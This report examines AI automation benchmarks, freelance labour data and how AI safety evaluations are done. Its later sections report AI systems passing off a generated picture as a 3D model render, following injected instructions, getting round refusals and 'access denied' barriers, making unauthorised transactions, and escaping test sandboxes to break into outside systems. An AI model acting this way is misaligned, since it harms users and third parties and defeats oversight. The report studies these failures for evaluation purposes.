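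Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which better protects against inflated scores. Evaluators had at most 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average. That is long enough to spot a truncated video, but they could miss a wrong dimension inside a 3D model, and such errors will matter more as the obvious ones become rarer.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is less than half the average project's value. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality, and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. They judged 35.7% to be incomplete, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

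### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added results for three newer models. The number of accepted projects below follows from the percentages:

| Agent or model | Results published | Budget per project | Accepted projects | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | Not reported | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | Not reported | 10 | 4.2% |
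| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $50 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | $50 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $150 | 38 | 15.8% |

Early coverage, including The Decoder's, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Center first published that figure when the run covered only 218 projects, so it corresponds to 35 successes. Fable 5 must have succeeded on three of the remaining 22 projects, which lowered the rate to 15.8%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 240 projects, which puts the rate for similar work at roughly 12% to 21%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer, but neither appears to have a published RLI score yet.

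Some of the rise since October 2025 came from giving agents more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, both with an added tool for operating software through the screen.

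The Center also paired each worker agent with a critic, because workers tend to overrate their own output. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center reports that the critic helps but gives no scores without it, so its share of the improvement is unknown. More time and software alone evidently didn't greatly improve the results, since Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%.

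Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because its tokens cost more, and with $50 it would have run out on too many projects. The larger budget makes sense for measuring what the model can do, but it makes the comparison with Opus 4.8 less useful to a buyer. If every attempt had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost $947 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. The actual costs were probably well below that, since the Center chose limits that most attempts wouldn't reach. The Center has not yet tested how much each model improves with more money.

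### Which kinds of work succeed

The July report doesn't break scores down by field. In 2025 the few successes were mostly in sound and images, such as effects for a retro video game, vocals separated from a song, logos and advertisements. Agents also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. They often failed at architecture, games and web development, where they had to use the result or look around it to find their mistakes.

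In the Center's examples from July, Fable 5 improved on earlier attempts at an engagement ring design, a floor plan and a tree-care advertisement, but a client wouldn't have accepted any of the three. The ring client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than before, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

GPT-5.5's 3D model of a redesigned bathroom was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 also produced an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but was made with an image generator. A client who saw only the picture might have paid for the work and discovered the problem when a builder needed the dimensions.

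How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On the RLI, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as human working time increases. Current models can't transcribe music, even when a professional could do it quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against summarising RLI results by time horizon, which is the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. METR popularised that measure using mainly software tasks, where longer work tends to be harder for AI.

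### Why AI judges overrated the work

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It set the judge's passing threshold so that four earlier models received about the same combined score as from people, then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
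| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge gave GPT-5.5 a higher score than people gave Fable 5. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help track which model is better, but it is unreliable for estimating how much work a model can complete.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. To discover that the bathroom picture is fake, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right program. An agent that can't operate the program well will see only the convincing picture. The threshold probably made this worse, because earlier models often failed in obvious ways, and a threshold that catches empty files may miss subtler faults. The critic in the worker-critic loop presumably misses similar faults, which would limit how much it can improve the work.

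### GDPval, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's research tasks

Other tests of professional work give much higher scores. Brand and Burnham compared the RLI with GDPval, from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor:

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
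| Usual output | Images, video, 3D models, sound | Text answers | Office documents |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Judging | People decide whether a client would accept it | An AI model checks a list of facts | Experts compare it with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The best RLI score has since risen to 15.8%, and newer models have probably raised the other two scores too. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval combines the 60% of comparisons in which experts preferred its work and the 14% they called ties. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the best model in OpenAI's original 2025 GDPval study matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the tasks.

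Differences between models explain little of the gap, since Opus 4.6 held the top score on both the RLI (4%) and APEX-Agents (30%). Task length doesn't explain the gap well either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval, and longer RLI projects are no harder for agents than shorter ones.

File types probably matter more. A language model can write a report directly and build a spreadsheet with code, while an animated advertisement depends on drawing, timing and software that agents handle less well. Designers also used Photoshop or Fusion 360 for some RLI projects. Neither program runs on the agents' Linux desktop, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives.

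APEX-Agents tasks are harder than their short text answers make them look, because agents must find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. The benchmark's makers also used language models to revise the tasks to be more difficult. GDPval gives agents everything they need or lets them search for it on the web. About 5% of its tasks require forecasts for periods that have since passed, so an agent may find the actual outcome online.

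The judging standards differ too. A legal memo with one wrong date might still win a comparison on GDPval if the expert's version is dull, but lose credit under a checklist that includes the date. On the RLI, work that a client refuses to accept counts as a complete failure, no matter how much of it is right.

OpenAI measured something closer to everyday delegation in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

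These tasks came from real work, but OpenAI's researchers chose which ones to delegate. They probably kept the tasks they expected an agent to fail, which would raise the success rate. The two figures understate the agents' improvement if the researchers delegated harder work in October than in March, and overstate it if they only learned which tasks to avoid. OpenAI was also assessing its own models, and the users knew them unusually well.

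### From rising scores to replaced jobs

In his newsletter, Clark, in *Import AI 464*, asks what will happen to online employment when the RLI score reaches 80%. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the highest-scoring model. He expects organisations with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy. The argument from rising scores to replaced workers needs several premises:

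1. Automation rates will keep rising.
2. Assistants that complete benchmark projects will also complete similar projects for real clients.
3. Those projects make up most of what people in the affected jobs do.
4. Using the assistant will cost less than hiring someone, once the client has counted failures and checking.
5. New tasks and extra demand will not make up for the lost work.

Completed projects rose from six to 38 in nine months, which is evidence that progress will continue, even if better software and larger budgets explain part of the rise. Success on the RLI is also better evidence of success with real clients than success on most tests, because its projects come from past paid work. But its researchers checked that every brief was complete, and real clients often find out what they want only when they see a draft.

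Brand and Burnham's main objection is that the three benchmarks leave out parts of what people do in a job, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace a whole profession. In each benchmark, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits the result. It never has to ask what the client meant, negotiate a change or remember why the company rejected a similar design last year. Once agents score highly, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

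The objection applies less to freelancers. Brand and Burnham themselves say self-contained instructions are fairly realistic for freelance projects. Employers can also cut jobs without automating all of anyone's work. Suppose five designers spend 80% of their time producing drafts and 20% talking to clients. If assistants take over the drafts, one designer has enough time to talk to all the clients. The other four keep their jobs only if checking the drafts takes a lot of time or the firm finds more work.

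Cost can be a stronger barrier than the falling price of AI suggests. Suppose a client tries the assistant first and hires a professional if it fails. Let p be the assistant's chance of success, H the professional's price, c the cost of the attempt and k the cost of checking it. Trying the assistant saves money on average only if

$$c+k<pH$$

At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, using it for a $200 project is worthwhile only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $32. The limit is $316 for a $2,000 project. If the success rate were Clark's 80%, the limit for the $200 project would be $160. Clients who know which jobs suit an assistant can do better than these averages by giving it only those jobs.

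Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, the fall in the total price of the 240 projects when the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each one. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it overstates the savings for a client who doesn't know in advance which projects would succeed. Margondai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the claim that models do GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. That comparison counts only the cost of running the model, not of writing the instructions, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

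Employment may not fall even if assistants are cheaper than workers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices may increase demand. A shop that would not pay $600 for an advertisement might commission several at $100 each and hire someone to manage them. OpenAI benefits if people believe this, but earlier technologies often had that effect.

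Clark replies that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people can find new work at which they have an advantage. Mazeika and colleagues add that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, whereas an AI system with general abilities might be able to. Much of the disagreement is about speed, which a benchmark of existing projects can't measure.

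### What has happened to freelancers

Freelance markets should show the effects of automation early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. Their data cover 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

They gave each line of work an exposure score, which is the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less without losing quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then estimated

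$$Y_{iq}=\beta_0+\rho E_i+\lambda\,\text{Post}_q+\theta\,(E_i\times\text{Post}_q)+u_{iq}$$

Y is the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts that worker i won in quarter q. E is the exposure score, rescaled so that the most exposed work scores 1. Post is 1 from the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and u is the unexplained remainder. λ measures changes that affected everyone, and θ measures the additional change in exposed work.

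The most exposed work had about 7% fewer contracts than unexposed work (estimated θ = −0.0725). In the last year of data, the gap was 9.6%. For a freelancer with average exposure, the overall estimate implies only about 2% fewer contracts. These percentages are approximate because freelancers won no contracts in more than half of the quarters.

Siddiq and Zhang also tested what helps a freelancer get hired by measuring how much profiles and prices each helped to predict the number of contracts. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Some of the 7.8% is an automatic result of the drop in contracts, so the rise for price is better evidence of a change in hiring, although price had already begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Clients may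 believe that AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers, as it did in several trials of people using assistants.

The study probably understates the losses. It includes only people whose profiles were still on Upwork in March 2026, so it misses anyone who gave up and closed their account. Its scores also measure exposure only to language models. Siddiq and Zhang's example of unexposed work is audio and music production, where agents had some of their first successes on the RLI. If multimodal assistants have also taken work from sound editors, the comparison group has lost work too, and the gap between the groups is smaller than the full effect.

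OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, sounds more encouraging because it reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures through April 2026. AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and month. Their hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

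AI-related projects therefore seem to be bigger, but there is little evidence that they pay better for the time spent. The figures are correlations and cover only work that clients posted, so they leave out cases such as a shop owner who makes a logo with ChatGPT instead of hiring a designer. Both partners have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells the assistants and Upwork earns money from the projects. Upwork also builds on OpenAI's models, according to an OpenAI customer story.

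The work that disappears seems to be mostly small jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. The median RLI project is worth $200. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, so the decline isn't all due to AI but affects beginners most. Employees may be experiencing something similar. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI is affecting the American labour market through slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

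Assistants' failures also create work. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, counts 10,760 requests to fix AI mistakes on the marketplace Freelancer.com between August 2025 and June 2026. Such requests rose 87% in a year. One client wanted an editor to repair about 100 AI-generated pictures for a tarot deck, some with extra fingers and badly drawn legs. The automation rate for that deck is zero, yet the client had already chosen to hire someone to repair the pictures instead of commissioning an illustrator. A picture could take two or three hours to fix, and the editor turns down some of these jobs because remaking the pictures from scratch is easier.

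## What evaluations must cover

Anyone who looked at the tarot pictures could see the extra fingers. Other faults appear only when someone uses an assistant in a particular way, such as speaking instead of typing, so a developer can find them before release only by testing that use.

Coverage is the share of what a product can do, and of the ways it can do it, that its tests reach. If U is the set of all the ways to use a product and T is the set that the tests reach, then

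$$C=\frac{\sum_{x\in T}w(x)}{\sum_{x\in U}w(x)}$$

The weight w(x) measures how much a particular way of using the product matters. Tests of typed questions might cover most of what people do with an assistant but far less of the harm it could cause, so C depends heavily on the choice of weights.

A model can pass every test in a set that covers very little. A test can also cover a case and still miss a fault in it. For example, the pottery club's treasurer could test her sign-up form alone all afternoon without finding an error that occurs only when two people press "Send" at once.

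### Counting the combinations

Take an assistant that accepts text, images, sound and video, and produces text, images, speech, music and video. Speech and music are both sound, but they count separately here because different models usually produce them. A request can use any combination of at least one input, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities, and the reply can use any of 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of outputs. Together these make 465. If the assistant also has six tools that can each be on or off, such as search, code, file editing, connectors, computer use and publishing, the total is

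$$(2^4-1)(2^5-1)\times 2^6=15\times 31\times 64=29{,}760$$

A tester who tries each input with each output, one at a time and without tools, runs 20 tests. These cover 4.3% of the 465 combinations of inputs and outputs, and 0.07% of the 29,760 combinations when tools are also counted.

One trial of each combination wouldn't be enough, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about 89 million to show this for every combination. That still leaves out languages, long conversations and different kinds of harm. But many combinations are nearly identical in practice, so the number of combinations exaggerates the number of separate risks.

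### How testers shorten the list

The simplest shortcut is to test each ability separately, which assumes that abilities don't affect one another. Software engineers often use pairwise testing instead. They treat each input, output and tool as a switch, and choose combinations so that every pair of switches is tested with both on, both off, and each on without the other. For the 15 switches here, seven combinations are enough. But pairwise testing assumes that no fault depends on three or more settings. It could miss an assistant that publishes a false caption only when it has a photograph to describe, permission to publish, and no search tool to check the facts.

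Developers can also sample from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based on difficult conversations from its products, and a simulation in which Astra worked through more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. Sampling focuses testing on what people do with the products, but it relies on future users resembling past ones. It can't cover a feature that nobody has used yet, and OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

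A fourth method starts from the worst outcomes and tests for the abilities they would require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. This focuses testing where failure would do the most harm, as long as the testers have thought of the right outcomes.

### The argument for testing less

Developers who mainly test a language model in text can defend the practice with three premises:

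1. A model that refuses a harmful request in text also refuses it in images and speech.
2. Parts that are safe separately are safe together.
3. Testing the model tests the product.

Some evidence supports each of the three premises, but none is reliable enough to justify limiting an evaluation to thorough text tests and a brief check of each specialist model. Those tests would cover the whole assistant if all three premises were true.

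### Whether refusals carry over from text

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models, released in July 2026, that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI wrote harmful requests based on its safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the models. Both models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category. OpenAI takes this as a sign that safety training carries over to speech when the danger is clear.

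The results were less uniform on difficult requests from real users, who are often vaguer and more persistent. GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score on sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Neither drop was statistically significant. OpenAI says it transcribed these recordings before generating the replies. If the models received only the transcripts, this test did not cover tone of voice.

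These comparisons are between new and old voice models. A direct test of the premise would give one model the same requests as typed text, as speech and as words in a picture, then compare the refusals. The prompt-injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 come closer. Attackers succeeded far more often when the model worked through the screen than when it was coding. The tasks also differed, so the screenshots may not be the only cause, but the coding result alone would have underestimated the risk on screen.

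Image generators rely heavily on filters, so whether the generator itself has learned to refuse matters less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one set of checks examines a request before it reaches the image model, and another examines the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. These are the results for the image model called Sunburst:

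| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

The last column gives the number of unsafe images shown as a share of all prompts that did not lead to a safe image. The filters stopped nearly all the sexual images but missed more than a fifth of the images that could help someone commit a crime or other wrongdoing. A nude is probably easier to recognise than a picture whose harm depends on how someone plans to use it. A second image model, Flare, showed unsafe images for 1.41% of prompts, and the older Images 2.0 for 1.64%, but none of the differences in the last column were statistically significant.

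### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Suppose a fraudster wants donations for an injured dog that doesn't exist. An image model makes a picture of a dog with a bandaged leg, a language model writes an appeal, a speech generator reads it in a warm voice, and a hosting service publishes everything with a link to an outside payment company. A real animal shelter might ask for the same things. Each filter could correctly approve the part it checks, because the fraud depends on how the parts work together and on the dog not existing, which none of the parts reveals.

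Combined abilities can also cause unintended harm. A club secretary might ask for a public gallery of members' photographs with captions. If one photograph shows an addressed envelope on a table, a model that reads small print well could include the member's address in the caption. Testing image reading and web publishing separately would not reveal this problem, because each is useful when someone asks for it.

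It is hard to decide what a test of GPT-Live covers because the voice model passes difficult requests to one of OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI says the voice product "inherits" the flagship model's safeguards for biological risks. That is reasonable if the flagship receives everything it needs to recognise the danger. But if a child asks the question and only the words are passed on, the flagship can't judge the user's age from the sound of their voice. OpenAI ran its voice tests with delegation switched on, as in the product, so they cover the connection between the models, which a separate text test of the flagship would not.

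Agents can also affect other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, where other agents had supposedly posted improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Its tests also don't measure how often agents working for the same user contact one another, which OpenAI had seen happen internally.

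Interaction between the parts can also make a product safer. A model that sometimes attempts a harmful action is less dangerous if another system reviews its actions. Testing only the parts can therefore make a product look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Whether testing the model tests the product

OpenAI ran the same models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and project software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. In half of the comparison, the models also received a confirmation policy. This policy, which users get by default, lists actions that need the user's approval.

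| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

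A page of policy instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths without any change to its weights. Testing Sol without those instructions would have greatly overstated the risk of such transactions for users. The same policy helped much less with Astra and didn't reduce its data leaks at all, so a safeguard's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

Two of OpenAI's other tests show how much a result can depend on details of the product. In one, after an automatic reviewer built into Codex refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the barrier came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If OpenAI had run only the first test, Astra would have appeared to respect every barrier.

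A product can also add risks that tests of the model alone cannot detect. Many of the exposed applications described earlier looked normal to their owners but lacked proper access rules. A model that usually writes sound code can still leave out one rule, so finding such a fault requires testing the finished site and its database.

Developers sometimes test whole products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covered a product that combined a browser, a terminal for running code, a research tool and connections to services such as Google Drive. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card that covers "dots", a line of agents that use Astra and run continuously.

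### What current system cards test

In 2024 OpenAI covered GPT-4o's modalities in one document, the *GPT-4o System Card*, which focused on speech but also evaluated text and images. By late 2026 it published separate cards for its main, image and voice models. This makes it easier to test each model closely but leaves no obvious place to evaluate the connections between them. Those connections are also growing in number. According to its card, ChatGPT Images 2.0 introduced a mode in which the system searches the web and reasons before it draws, so a picture can now contain claims that the assistant found online minutes earlier.

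Testing helped reveal the risk of voice imitation. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice during testing. IT Brief UK reports that GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards meant to stop it from imitating real people. OpenAI's testers started before the model had any safety training and found that it already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation. They then concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

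For video, Google DeepMind had specialists from outside the development team attack Gemini Omni Flash, used automated attacks, and held ethics and safety reviews before release. Part of the protection for people's likeness is built into the product. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* explains that users must record themselves speaking a series of numbers before they can create an avatar. This makes it harder to turn someone else's photograph into an avatar, but anyone who offers the same model through another product may need their own check. Google initially withheld features that change speech in a video while it continued testing them.

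Persuasion gets less attention than it once did. OpenAI's original framework tracked it as a potentially severe risk, but the company removed it from the framework in 2025. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Testers of GPT-Live did look for scams and manipulation, but testing whether a model will write a misleading message doesn't measure how many people would believe it. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the same false claim as text, speech or a video with a familiar face, and compare how much each version changes their opinions.

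An outside test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, suggests that a developer's own categories can miss some kinds of deception. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (4 December 2026) found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. OpenAI had reported unsafe images for only 0.35% of political prompts with Sunburst. The results don't necessarily conflict, because NewsGuard probably tested a later version and looked for one specific kind of deception, while OpenAI counted violations of its own policies.

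Claude models output text, so Anthropic has less need to test for cloned voices or fake photographs. But Claude can use other companies' voice and image generators through tools. Anthropic's tests of hijacked agents cover coding, screen use and other tools separately.

| Ability | What developers test | What they leave to the product | What those tests don't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | Harmful requests that combine text and pictures | Monitoring of use | The same requests in text alone |
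| Image output | Prompts for prohibited images in nine categories | Filters on requests and pictures | How far a picture changes beliefs |
| Voice | Real and synthetic requests, impersonation, scams | Preset voices, ending a call | The same requests typed |
| Video | Attacks by specialists and automated systems | Proof that an avatar shows the user | Speech editing, withheld at launch |
| Computer use | Payments, leaks and damage in simulated workplaces | Confirmation policy, monitoring | Contact between one user's agents |
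| Publishing | The model's coding and general safety | Owners' checks, reports of abuse | Access rules and data on finished sites |

The last row has the largest gap. The recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include cards for images, voice and a specialised cybersecurity model, but none for ChatGPT Sites. To produce a useful card for Sites, OpenAI would generate several hundred sites from ordinary requests, then use ordinary attacks to try to read each site's private records as a stranger.

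### How benchmarks wear out

Even a test that covers the right ability can stop measuring it. Scores may get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models, or the answers may end up in training data. Flaws in the test also matter more as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed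 each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

Many of the hidden tests rejected working solutions. One required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the problem description. If none of the 82 flawed problems could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only about three points above 80.9%. Models could still pass some of these problems by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original problems or fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

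OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit with AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so at least 56 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. Some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete fixes, so broken tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

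Safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of hijacking through connectors and search because recent models nearly always pass them. It also considers HealthBench, a test of medical answers, close to the point where noise hides any further progress. Removing such tests makes sense, but developers should keep a few of the old questions so they can notice if a later model gets worse at something earlier models could do reliably.

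Replacing a test also makes it harder to measure progress over time. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a score in roughly this way:

$$\text{score}=h_{b,v}\big(\theta_m(t),p,r,j\big)+\text{error}$$

θ is the ability of model m at time t, and the function h converts it into a score. The score also depends on the benchmark b and its version v, the testing procedure p, the computing budget r and the judge j. If any of these changes between two tests, the score can change even if the model stays the same.

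Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its time-horizon test. If one model's time horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it would typically be about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Joining the two sets of results into one line could therefore make progress seem to speed up when only the test had changed. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

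The audit, which runs to August 2026, also found that the evidence comes from few sources. It covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmarks, but METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa chose the systems to study forecasts, so other records may be more varied. But METR's tasks are mainly about software, so this record provides very little evidence about how multimodal assistants handle images, speech or video.

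### When a cybersecurity test reaches real systems

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that tests of their models had affected outside organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that also affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in another company's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

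The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that users get. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, and it gave METR wide access to investigate independently.

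To measure how much damage a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, testers have to remove them. This makes the test more dangerous than the product in one respect, so the test environment has to provide the protection that the model lacks. Telling the model that a target is imaginary provides no protection. It may even increase the danger, because a model that treats an attack as permitted is less likely to stop.

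A correct network setting would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. For tests that need a live connection, testers could limit the model to an approved list of addresses and have a person or another system ready to stop the run.

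When a test doesn't need an internet connection, evaluators can block all outside traffic with equipment that the model can't control, and check the block before each run by trying to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. It also requires new models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them.

OpenAI based a new test on its own incident. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services during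 unusually hard problems, so Astra might still exceed its authority elsewhere.

### Monitoring after release

Nobody can test 29,760 combinations thoroughly, which is a good reason to put more effort into monitoring products after release. Monitoring shows which combinations matter in real use and reveals things that testers would not have thought of. OpenAI built its tests for GPT-Live partly from what it had seen people do with its earlier voice product, and it now monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

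Monitoring has to work at an enormous scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. Suppose one in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each week it would flag 38,000 harmful images and about 4 million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Human reviewers couldn't check them all, and blocking every flagged image would annoy millions of people.

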